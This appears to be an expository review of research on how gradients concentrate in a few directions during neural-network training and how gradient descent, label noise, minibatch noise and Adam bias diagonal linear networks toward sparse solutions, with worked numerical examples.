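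Finding eigenvectors is slow, so for a wider range of networks the paper used an indicator that is faster to compute, the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $Hg$. It estimated that this cosine would be about 0.87 for a random vector in the top subspace and far lower for one in the whole parameter space. The measured averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across learning rates, batch sizes and architectures, and the value for a network trained with Adam was 0.89.

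Although the gradient was concentrated in a few directions, those directions involved many weights. The leading eigenvector had non-zero entries throughout the network, and its largest entries, in the output layer, were only about four times the size of typical entries in the first hidden layer.

The paper then argued that learning may happen mostly in the top subspace. To first order, a step of $-\eta g$ lowers the loss by $\eta \lVert g \rVert^2$, so if nearly all of $\lVert g \rVert^2$ lies in the top subspace, a step that uses only that part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much. The paper noted that this argument relies on a linear approximation and left the direct test to future work.

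### Training inside and outside the subspace

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran that test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a two-layer transformer on 1,000 movie-review sentences, with batches of 50 examples. They began with ordinary SGD and switched once the gradient lined up with the top subspace, which they defined as the running average of $\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert / \lVert g \rVert$ passing 0.95. This ratio is not squared, so 0.95 corresponds to about 90% of the squared norm.

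From then on they projected every step, using one of two rules:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P g \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, (I - P)\, g$$

Here $P$ projects onto the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors, which they recomputed at every step. The left rule keeps the part of the gradient inside that span, and the right rule keeps the rest.

The training loss stopped falling, and in the long run rose slowly, when steps were confined to the top subspace. It fell as well as under ordinary SGD when the part of each step inside that subspace was removed, although that part made up most of the step. Both networks still had much to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Training inside the subspace also failed with a different loss function and on two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8.

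Song and colleagues traced the alignment to minibatch noise. When they switched the digit classifier from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, the share of the gradient in the top subspace dropped almost at once from near 1 to near 0. Switching back to SGD restored it. Yet SGD and full-batch gradient descent followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

They explained this with a two-parameter model whose loss, $L(x, y) = \frac{1}{2}(1000x^2 + y^2)$, is steep in $x$ and nearly flat in $y$. Minibatch sampling randomly adds $100xy$ to the loss or subtracts it, and the learning rate is 0.0001. Suppose $y = 0.5$. Each step shrinks $x$ by a tenth, and the noise then pushes it up or down by 0.005, so $x$ keeps fluctuating with a typical size of about 0.011. At $x = 0.01$ the full gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, and the $x$ coordinate holds 99.75% of its squared norm. But the loss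 is 0.175, and training $x$ alone cannot remove the 0.125 that comes from $y$.

The same example shows where the first-order argument goes wrong. With $x$ fluctuating at this size, the formula predicts that movement in $x$ lowers the loss by about 0.013 per step. The noise and the steep curvature add about 0.013 back, so movement in $x$ leaves the loss unchanged on average. The loss falls over time because $y$ shrinks by one part in ten thousand at each step.

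Alignment can also arise without noise. With a large learning rate, full-batch gradient descent lined up with the top subspace because the weights overshot back and forth across the steep directions. Here too, training failed when steps were restricted to the subspace but worked with steps outside it. In the digit classifier, only 5% to 50% of the length of Adam's steps lay inside the top subspace, and projecting the steps onto it also stopped the loss from falling.

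These experiments used small datasets and mainly tracked training loss. They also do not show that training needs many dimensions. Song and colleagues point to earlier work that trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. That work built its subspace from the weights' earlier path through training. In the two-parameter model, such a path runs mostly along $y$, where the gradient is small.

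*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) ran a similar projection test with a different matrix, the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. Training within either of two subspaces, of roughly 750 and 1,000 dimensions, did little harm to the final test loss, while training within a third, the "bulk", made no progress. Song and colleagues found that training in the "bulk" works, but the results do not conflict because they use the word for a different subspace, everything outside the top Hessian subspace.

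### Credit for each parameter

A parameter can have a large gradient and still contribute nothing if it swings back and forth. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, measured contributions with a method they named Loss Change Allocation, which splits every change in the loss among the individual parameters. For one training step, the credit of parameter $i$ is approximately

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\, \left(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\right)$$

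The derivative is computed on the entire training set, although the optimizer uses only a minibatch. A negative value means the parameter's movement helped lower the loss, and a positive value means it helped raise the loss. A parameter that did not move gets zero, however large its gradient.

The credits should add up to the actual change in loss, but in this simple version they don't, because the gradient changes during a step. For ResNet-20 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, it overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%. Lan and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and used shorter intervals where needed, which reduced the error for that network to 0.03%. The first-order argument for learning in the top Hessian subspace uses the same simple approximation.

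Barely more than half of the parameters helped at a typical step. The table leaves out parameters with exactly zero credit, and SGD here includes momentum.

| Network and data | Helping, SGD | Helping, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 50.2% |

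In the fully connected network, around 20% of parameters had zero credit, mostly because some pixels at the edge of the digit images are always blank. The weights attached to those pixels have a gradient of exactly zero.

Lan and colleagues also looked for a fixed group of parameters that always helped, but found none. Most weights helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half. In ResNet-20 the average weight reversed direction once every 6.7 steps. This is consistent with weights bouncing across steep valleys while slower movement reduces the loss. However, Lan and colleagues measured single weights, while Song and colleagues measured directions that combine them.

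Although helping and hurting were evenly split, parameters did not contribute equally. The credits had heavy tails, and contributions from the tails were about three times larger than under a Gaussian distribution. A minority of large movements therefore accounted for a disproportionate share of the changes in loss, both downward and upward.

Whole layers could also raise the loss over a full training run, as the first and last layers of ResNet-20 did consistently across ten runs with SGD. Freezing the last layer at its random initial weights improved the final training loss. Freezing the first layer stopped it from raising the loss, but the network did no better, because neighboring layers then reduced the loss less. So a parameter's credit describes the path that training took, and does not reliably predict what would happen without that parameter.

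Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late, because momentum of 0.9 makes each step rely on gradients that are on average nine steps old. As they reduced the momentum of the last layer only, that layer shifted from hurting to helping, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay, and nearby layers began to hurt instead. But every layer helped in both digit classifiers trained with SGD and in AllCNN trained with Adam.

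### Concentration by word

Saphra and Lopez (2019), in *Sparsity Emerges Naturally in Neural Language Models*, studied how concentrated the gradient is for different words. They used plain SGD to train a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network then common for language, on 227 million words of English Wikipedia. For each word the model had to predict, they took the gradient with respect to the 200 outputs of the top LSTM layer and measured its concentration with the norm ratio, which for 200 numbers runs from 0.07 to 1.

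Frequent words produced more concentrated gradients than rare ones, and this link grew stronger during training. For closed-class words, such as prepositions and pronouns, which form a small, fixed vocabulary, the link was strong early on and then leveled off. It kept growing throughout training for open-class words such as nouns and verbs, whose classes keep gaining members. A comparison of 120 words of each type with similar average frequencies was meant to rule out frequency as the explanation for this difference.

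Saphra and Lopez argued that a highly concentrated gradient mainly modifies "a few specific pathways" in the network. They hypothesized that a few specialized units come to handle common words, but did not test this by removing or freezing any units. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model is already confident about common words and their gradients are therefore small everywhere, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values hardly fell as words became more common.

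The pattern could also come from the output weights. The gradient with respect to the layer's output is the average of all words' output weights, weighted by predicted probability, minus the output weights of the correct word. If common words have output weights with a few large entries, their gradients will tend to be concentrated even if nothing upstream is specialized.

The batch affects how much of this concentration carries over to the weights. For a single word in a simple linear layer, the norm ratio of the weight gradient is exactly the product of the ratios for the layer's input and for the gradient at its output. But each minibatch held 40 sequences of up to 35 words, so its gradient sums over as many as 1,400 predictions. If different words concentrate on different units, the sum is more spread out than the gradients for individual words.

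### Gradients of layer outputs

Chmiel, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural gradients are near-lognormal*, also studied gradients with respect to layer outputs, which backpropagation uses to compute the weight gradients. They compared the absolute values of the nonzero gradients with log-normal and normal distributions. Across BERT (a language transformer) and four image classifiers, the largest gap between the measured cumulative distribution and the best-fitting log-normal ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, versus 0.22 to 0.46 for a normal distribution.

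A log-normal can be mildly or extremely concentrated, depending on its spread. For CIFAR-100 networks, the logarithm of the gradient size had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.5, and the paper's formulas treat that logarithm as base 2. A standard deviation of 2.5 in base 2 is about 1.7 in natural logarithms, and at that spread the largest 1% of values would hold about 87% of the squared norm. The spread was larger for ImageNet networks, from 3 to 5.5. This calculation assumes that the largest values also follow the log-normal shape, which a comparison of cumulative distributions tests only weakly.

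Chmiel and colleagues used the fit to set most of these gradients to zero during training. Their method leaves any value with magnitude above a threshold $\alpha$ unchanged. A smaller value $x$ becomes $\alpha$ with the original sign, with probability $|x|/\alpha$, and otherwise becomes zero. They reached up to 85% zeros on ImageNet without losing accuracy. As with error feedback, this does not show that the small values are useless, because the method preserves their average contribution. For example, a value of $0.1\alpha$ becomes $\alpha$ one time in ten.

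The spread also differed between layers, and the first and last layers were unlike the rest. A threshold that suits one layer can therefore remove too much from another. Aji and Heafield had the same problem with weight gradients in their translation model.

### When a layer's gradient has low rank

The measurements left open why a gradient should be concentrated in a few directions at all. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, derived an answer for a network with one hidden layer. Arranged as a matrix with one row per input and one column per hidden neuron, the gradient of the first-layer weights is proportional to

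$$X^\top \left[ (r a^\top) \circ \sigma'(X W^\top) \right]$$

The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $r$ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on each example. $W$ and $a$ are the first- and second-layer weights, $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the activation function, and $\circ$ denotes entrywise multiplication.

If the slope were the same everywhere, as in a linear network, the matrix would be a multiple of $(X^\top r)\, a^\top$. It would have rank one, so every neuron's gradient would be a multiple of $X^\top r$. With a curved activation, the slope varies between examples and neurons. Its average still gives a rank-one term, and the variation around the average adds a remainder.

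What the remainder does depends on the data. Sonthalia and colleagues assumed Gaussian inputs with extra spread in one direction, of size $n^\nu$ for $n$ training examples. Under some further conditions on the weights and the data, and for smooth activations when the spread is below $n^{1/2}$, the gradient has these forms:

| Extra spread in one direction | Approximate form of the gradient |
|---|---|
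| Below $n^{1/4}$ | Rank one |
| From $n^{1/4}$ to $n^{1/2}$ | Rank two |
| $n^{1/2}$ or more | Rank one, along the high-spread direction |

With the 750 examples used in the simulations, the boundaries are at about 5 and 27 times the spread in the other directions, ignoring constant factors. At the top of the range, the strongest direction in the inputs dominates the gradient, whether or not it is the most useful one for predicting the target. ReLU, whose slope jumps between 0 and 1, weakened the term driven by the prediction errors relative to smooth activations. Adding noise to the inputs strengthened that term, while penalizing the network's sensitivity to its inputs strengthened the term along the high-spread direction.

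A rank-one gradient can still be nonzero at every weight in the layer. In this model all the second-layer weights are 1 or −1, so if the neurons have similar average slopes, the rank-one term from the prediction errors gives each neuron a gradient of about the same size.

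## By 2020: how plain gradient descent selects sparse solutions

The groups that measured gradients between 2018 and 2020 could not explain why training would prefer a solution with few features, because their networks were too complicated to solve by hand. Theorists studied models small enough to solve exactly. By 2020 they had shown that gradient descent without a penalty term can reach either a dense or a sparse solution to the same problem, depending on how the model is parameterized and how large its initial weights are.

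### Two unknowns and one equation

Regression is underdetermined when there are fewer training examples than coefficients. Suppose we fit a linear model with coefficients $a$ and $b$ to a single training example with inputs $(2, 1)$ and target 2. Every pair $(a, b)$ on the line $2a + b = 2$ fits perfectly, including $(1, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(0.8, 0.4)$ and $(-1, 4)$.

As in the earlier example with ten inputs, ordinary gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, here $(0.8, 0.4)$. Getting from there to any other solution means moving along the line, at right angles to $(2, 1)$, which increases the norm.

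Two solutions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, have only one non-zero coefficient. Of all the solutions, $(1, 0)$ has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Its norm is 1, compared with 1.2 for $(0.8, 0.4)$ and 2 for $(0, 2)$. Statisticians have long used this sum as a substitute for counting non-zero coefficients. The lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, adds it to the loss as a penalty.

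### A gradient proportional to the weight

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyzed a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares:

$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$$

This is a diagonal linear network, which corresponds to a two-layer network without activation functions in which each hidden unit connects to only one input, so each coefficient is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. If the two weights start with the same size, they stay the same size, and their product becomes a square. The second set of weights, $w_-$, allows negative coefficients and lets every coefficient start at zero while the weights are nonzero.

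The model can represent exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but it trains differently. Let $G_i = \partial L / \partial \beta_i$ be the gradient that an ordinary linear model would use. By the chain rule, the gradients of the weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{+,i}} = 2\, w_{+,i}\, G_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{-,i}} = -2\, w_{-,i}\, G_i$$

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the weight itself. For the same $G_i$, a weight ten times larger gets a gradient ten times larger, and if the step enlarges the weight, its next gradient is larger still. A weight at exactly zero has zero gradient and never moves.

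The two-coefficient example can be solved in full for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The loss is half the squared error. All four weights start at $\alpha$, the initialization scale, and $r = 2 - 2a - b$ is the remaining error. The weight $w_{+,a}$ then grows at the rate $4r\,w_{+,a}$ and $w_{+,b}$ at the rate $2r\,w_{+,b}$, while $w_{-,a}$ and $w_{-,b}$ shrink at the matching rates. With $\nu$ standing for four times the error accumulated over training, the coefficients are

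$$a = \alpha^2\left(e^{2\nu} - e^{-2\nu}\right) \qquad\qquad b = \alpha^2\left(e^{\nu} - e^{-\nu}\right)$$

Training stops when the error reaches zero, at $2a + b = 2$, which fixes $\nu$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, $e^\nu$ is about 99.75, which gives $a \approx 0.995$ and $b \approx 0.010$. The weight behind $a$ has grown about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to nearly 1. The weight behind $b$, growing at half the exponential rate, has grown only about tenfold, to 0.1, and squaring reduces that to 0.01.

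| Starting weights | $a$ | $b$ | Sum of absolute values | Largest share of the squared gradient held by one weight, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 | 40.2% |

This share starts at 40% in every row. With small starting weights, the gradient becomes concentrated and the solution becomes sparse, both because weights grow in proportion to their size. Neither the gradient nor the solution is strictly sparse, since no gradient coordinate is exactly zero before training ends and $b$ is small but not zero. Using a mask to freeze both of $b$'s weights from the start would have done no harm here, because training $a$ alone reaches almost exactly $(1, 0)$.

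This argument assumes that steps are proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. Adam's rescaling removes most of the advantage of a large weight. If the weights behind $a$ and $b$ grew at the same rate from 0.01, training would end near $(a, b) = (0.67, 0.67)$.

### The function that training minimizes

Woodworth and colleagues found what the diagonal network minimizes for any number of coefficients and any initialization scale. If all weights start at $\alpha$ and gradient flow fits the data exactly, it reaches the solution with the smallest value of

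$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\, \text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right)$$

They derived $Q_\alpha$ by working backward from the solution of the flow. Each final coefficient has the form $\beta_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(c_i)$, where the vector $c$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If a function $Q$ is smallest at this point among all exact fits, its gradient there must also be a weighted sum of the training inputs. Otherwise, moving in some direction along the set of exact fits would lower $Q$. The condition holds if the derivative of $Q$ with respect to $\beta_i$ is $\text{arcsinh}(\beta_i / 2\alpha^2)$, which equals $c_i$, and integrating that derivative gives $q$.

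When $\alpha$ is large, $\beta_i/\alpha^2$ is near zero and $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so the network minimizes the squared Euclidean norm, as ordinary gradient descent does. When $\alpha$ is tiny, $q(z)$ is about $|z| \log |z|$. The logarithm is nearly the same for all non-zero coefficients, so the network minimizes the sum of absolute values.

The solution can approach this second limit very slowly as the starting weights shrink. Woodworth and colleagues proved that exponentially small starting weights are enough to come close to the smallest sum of absolute values, and that some problems require them. Their guarantee often calls for much smaller weights than necessary. For two coefficients, a smallest sum of 1 and a tolerance of 1%, it holds only for weights below about $10^{-87}$, although 0.01 was small enough in the example. But if the inputs are $(2, 1.8)$ instead of $(2, 1)$, the two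 weights grow at similar rates, and starting at 0.01 leads to about $(0.73, 0.30)$. This solution is not close to sparse, even though its sum of absolute values is only 3% above the minimum. Reducing $b$ to 0.01 would require starting weights of about $10^{-10}$.

The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is not always the sparsest. Suppose there are two training examples with inputs $(0.1, 1, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0, 1)$, both with target 1. The sparsest solution is $(10, 0, 0)$, whose absolute values sum to 10, but a diagonal network with tiny starting weights goes to $(0, 1, 1)$, whose sum is 2. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) therefore states the preference for sparse solutions for data that satisfy the null space property, which rules out cases like this.

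The preference for sparse solutions depends as much on the diagonal structure as on small starting weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that a two-layer linear network with full weight matrices minimizes the Euclidean norm even when its starting weights are infinitesimally small. In the diagonal network, each input has its own weights, which can grow while those of other inputs stay small. These results don't establish whether anything in a practical network has the same effect.

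### Rich and kernel regimes

Theorists call the large-weight limit the kernel regime and the small-weight limit the rich regime. In the kernel regime, the weights change so little relative to their size that the model behaves as if it were linear in its weights, with features fixed at the start. In the last row of the table, the two weights that determine $a$ move from 10 to 10.02 and 9.98, which gives $a = 10.02^2 - 9.98^2 = 0.8$. All four weights move by about 0.2% or less, and the gradient keeps nearly the same direction.

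In the rich regime, the weights change by a large factor, and the direction of the gradient changes with them. Training therefore partly determines which features the model relies on, so researchers also call this the active or feature-learning regime.

The regime can determine how much data a model needs. If $k$ of $d$ coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are independent Gaussians, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values generalizes well from about $k \log d$ examples, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs about $d$. With 5 non-zero coefficients out of 3,000, that is about 40 examples compared with 3,000, ignoring constant factors.

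Woodworth and colleagues looked for the same transition in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on handwritten digits, multiplying its standard starting weights by a different factor in each run. Test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, although every network fit the training set perfectly. Standard starting weights were close to the edge of the kernel regime. The experiment measured test error, so it does not show that the better networks were sparse.

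For classification, the length of training also matters. A classifier can always lower its loss by making its predictions more confident, so the loss never reaches zero. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth et al., 2020) showed that a diagonal network leaves the kernel regime at any finite initialization scale if training continues long enough. But with large starting weights and two layers, the loss must first fall to a level that shrinks exponentially with $\alpha^2$. Some of the limiting behavior appeared only at losses far below $10^{-100}$, which no practical training run reaches. At realistic scales and losses, the small classifiers in the paper's simulations matched neither limit.

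### One coefficient at a time

Proportional growth also affects the order in which a network learns. A coefficient that starts tiny and grows exponentially stays negligible for most of its growth, then quickly reaches its full size. With small starting weights, the loss therefore stays flat for long stretches and drops suddenly each time a coefficient becomes large. Researchers call this incremental learning.

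*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) proved that coefficients switch on one after another while the active ones readjust to fit the data as well as they can. The proof covers only inputs that are each positively correlated with the target but not positively correlated with one another. Such problems have at least as many examples as coefficients, so they are not underdetermined. In a simulation, the last coefficient to switch on was the second largest and lowered the loss the most, so the order need not follow importance.

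In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) removed nearly all of these restrictions. They track the running total of each coefficient's negative gradient, $-\int G_i\, dt$. If time is measured in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, a coefficient stays at zero until its total reaches $+1$ or $-1$, and it can then take a value with that sign. Between these changes, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some directions. In the limit of vanishing starting weights, the sequence of saddle points ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

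When the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ clearly in size, the network learns one coefficient per jump, the largest first. A coefficient of size 2 switches on about twice as early as one of size 1. Correlated inputs can produce stranger paths. In one of their examples the true coefficients are $(-0.2, 2)$, and training passes through these points:

$$(0, 0) \to (0.2, 0) \to (0, 1.6) \to (-0.2, 2)$$

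The first coefficient switches on with the wrong sign because its input is correlated with the other input and can substitute for it at first. It then switches off and later switches back on with the right sign. Large gradients early in training therefore don't reliably identify the coefficients that matter most at the end.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extended the result to deeper networks and to a broader class of two-layer ones. They describe the time before a coefficient switches on as a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the architecture and, in deep networks, on the relative sizes of the starting weights. The speed is the strength of the correlation between the input and the remaining error. If coefficients have different distances, training minimizes a weighted sum of their absolute values,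 in which those with shorter distances are penalized less.

The weighting can change which features the network uses. On a problem with four coefficients and two examples, minimizing the plain sum gives a solution that uses the third and fourth coefficients, with values 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the first coefficient's weight in the sum changes the solution to the first and fourth, with values 1.0 and −0.71. Both solutions have two nonzero coefficients, so sparsity alone does not mean that a network has found the right features.

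### The price of small starting weights

If all the weights in a diagonal network are exactly zero, every gradient is zero and training never begins. This point is a saddle, and a network with tiny starting weights begins close to it and takes time to leave. In two-layer networks this time grows with $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights, so reducing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it. In three-layer networks each weight's gradient is proportional to the product of two other weights, and the time grows as $1/\alpha$, so the same reduction makes it a hundred times longer. To approximate the limit $\alpha \to 0$ in a simulation, Zhao and colleagues started from a scale of $10^{-60}$ and used high-precision arithmetic.

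Woodworth and colleagues found that with three or more layers, the starting weights no longer need to be exponentially small for the solution to be close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In practice, this allows sparse regression with moderate starting weights.

These results all assume full-batch gradient flow, without minibatch noise or large learning rates. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes how both can change the solution further. Zhao and colleagues list Adam as an open question.

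### Noisy data and early stopping

Fitting the targets exactly is the wrong goal when they contain noise. If 500 noisy examples come from a model with 5 non-zero coefficients, an exact fit generally takes at least 500 non-zero coefficients, however strongly training favors sparse solutions. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) and *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* (2019) showed that diagonal networks can still recover the true coefficients at the best possible statistical rate if training stops early. The stopped network leaves out true coefficients that are too small to distinguish from the noise.

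Early stopping works because the true coefficients are more strongly correlated with the error and so grow faster. This creates a window in which they have nearly reached their final values while the irrelevant ones are still tiny. In *Implicit Sparse Regularization*, Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested early stopping with 500 examples and 3,000 coefficients, 5 of them truly non-zero, and recovered the true values with networks of two, three and five layers. They proved that the window is wider for deeper networks and, beyond two layers, for smaller starting weights. Deeper networks needed many more steps to reach it.

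Stopping time acts much like the strength of an explicit penalty. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that, for tiny starting weights, the average of the coefficients up to a given time minimizes the lasso objective with a penalty inversely proportional to that time. So stopping earlier corresponds to a stronger penalty and a sparser model. The match is exact when every coefficient of the lasso solution, divided by the penalty, changes monotonically as the penalty weakens, and approximate otherwise. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 small random problems. At larger initialization scales, the corresponding penalty appears to be $Q_\alpha$. In the experiments in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026), networks stopped early closely tracked regression with that penalty.

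### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from weights set by earlier training. If the two-coefficient network starts with $b = 0.5$ and $a$'s weights at 0.01, the first gradient is about 35 times larger for the weight behind $b$ than for the weight behind $a$. Training ends near $(a, b) = (0.002, 1.997)$, whereas a network whose weights all started small would have reached $(1, 0)$. The gradient is concentrated on the coefficient the network already used, which need not be the most economical way to fit the new data.

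Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, derived the general rule for the implicit penalty on each coefficient, in the limit where its two layers start almost equal in size. A coefficient that was zero before fine-tuning is penalized by its absolute value, as usual. An inherited coefficient has no penalty, whatever its size, if it keeps its sign, and a penalty of twice its absolute value if its sign reverses. Fine-tuning in this model is therefore biased toward adding few new features but not toward leaving existing coefficients unchanged, so the rule does not imply sparse updates.

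Fine-tuning needs less data if the inherited features are right. Without noise and with random Gaussian inputs, the number of examples needed for exact recovery is on the order of $s + f + m \log d$, where $s$ is the number of relevant coefficients, $f$ the number of irrelevant ones inherited, and $m$ the number of relevant ones that are missing or have the wrong sign. With 50 relevant coefficients among 3,000, the formula gives about 450 when the model inherits nothing and 90 when it inherits 45 of them correctly, ignoring constant factors. With noisy data, training must again stop early, and even then the guarantee allows inherited irrelevant features to remain, because the bias does not push them toward zero.

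## 2020 to 2023: what noise and large learning rates add

Results on diagonal linear networks up to 2020 left out minibatch noise and large learning rates. Between 2020 and 2023, theorists added both to the model to see whether the randomness of SGD itself favors sparse solutions.

### Noise that scales with the weight

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, studied a diagonal network whose coefficients are plain squares, $\beta_i = v_i^2$. They trained it with label noise: at each step the algorithm picks one training example and randomly adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to its target or subtracts it. If $e$ is the network's error on that example, the update is

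$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \eta\,(e - s)\,x_i\, v_i, \qquad s = \pm\delta$$

The random part of the step, $\eta s x_i v_i$, is proportional to the weight, as every gradient in a diagonal network is.

Suppose noise is the only thing moving a weight, and each step raises or lowers it by 10%. One rise and one fall, in either order, multiply the weight by $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, so a weight that starts at 1 is at about 0.007 after 500 of each. If each step instead adds or subtracts 0.1 regardless of the weight's size, the weight typically ends up about 3 away from its starting point after 1,000 steps and keeps wandering. Noise that scales with the weight keeps it near zero because the noise shrinks with it.

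The weights of useful features escape this trap because the gradient pushes them up more strongly than the noise pulls them down. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 0.9, SGD with label noise can recover the true sparse coefficients from starting weights of any size. The early noise shrinks every weight below $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coefficients, so a large initialization in effect becomes a small one. As the learning rate then falls in two stages, the useful weights grow to their true values.

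The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs, true coefficients that are all 0 or 1, and a number of examples at least on the order of the square of the number of non-zero coefficients. It also needs very strong noise. With 100 coefficients and starting weights of 1, $\delta$ must be at least about 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the targets are only a few units in size.

Gaussian noise of equal size on every weight does not have this effect. HaoChen and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such noise has no stable distribution when all true coefficients are zero and there are at most a third as many examples as coefficients, because there are so many dense solutions. They also found that label noise restored the accuracy an image classifier lost when trained with large batches, but Gaussian noise did not.

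Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) note in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that this proof relied on a hand-designed learning-rate schedule, and that later work by Damian and colleagues found the same bias with a constant learning rate. After SGD has fitted the data, label noise slowly moves it toward exact fits with a smaller total curvature, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. In a diagonal network whose inputs all have the same mean square, that total is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is the lasso's penalty. With learning rate $\eta$, fitting the data takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps and the slow movement on the order of $1/\eta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, ignoring constants, they take 100 and 10,000 steps.

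Li, Wen and Lyu proved that Adam with label noise instead minimizes the sum of the square roots of those diagonal entries. In the diagonal network, this is the sum of the square roots of the coefficients' absolute values. The solutions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 1.41, so label noise pushes Adam, but not SGD, toward the sparse solution. In their sparse regression experiments, Adam recovered the true coefficients from less data than SGD did. Without noise, Adam's rescaling works against sparse solutions in a diagonal network. Adam also did not outperform SGD at recovering low-rank matrices, because its advantage depends on the solution being sparse in the coordinates.

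### Minibatch noise and the effective initialization

The noise in ordinary SGD comes only from sampling minibatches, with no label noise. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyzed this sampling noise in the network with $\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$, trained on one example at a time with a squared loss. They assumed fewer examples than coefficients and data that the network can fit exactly.

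The noise is the difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient. It is proportional to the weight, as label noise is. It is also proportional to the example's error, so its typical size scales with the square root of the loss and it vanishes when the network fits every example. HaoChen and colleagues noted that if SGD starts at a dense solution that fits the data exactly, it therefore stays there, whereas label noise would move it.

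Pesme and colleagues replaced SGD with a continuous-time model, called stochastic gradient flow, whose noise has this structure:

$$dw_{\pm} = -\nabla_{w_\pm} L\, dt \;\pm\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\eta L}{n}}\; w_{\pm} \odot \left(X^\top dB_t\right)$$

The $n$ rows of $X$ are the training inputs, $L$ is a quarter of the mean squared error, and $B_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. One unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps of SGD. The model simplifies the noise by giving every example the same average error and ignoring terms of order $1/n^2$.

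They proved that this flow converges with high probability to an exact fit, and that the fit minimizes the same function $Q_\alpha$ as noise-free gradient flow does, but with a smaller initialization scale. If all weights start at $\alpha$, the effective scale for coefficient $i$ is

$$\alpha_{\infty,i} = \alpha \exp\left(-2\, \eta\, s_i \int_0^\infty L\, dt\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the mean square of feature $i$ over the training set, which is its variance if its mean is zero. Suppose the product of the learning rate, $s_i$ and the integral of the loss is 1. The exponential is then $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and a starting scale of 0.1 acts like one of 0.0135. On the earlier problem $2a + b = 2$, gradient flow from 0.1 reached $(0.952, 0.097)$. From 0.0135 it would reach about $(0.993, 0.013)$.

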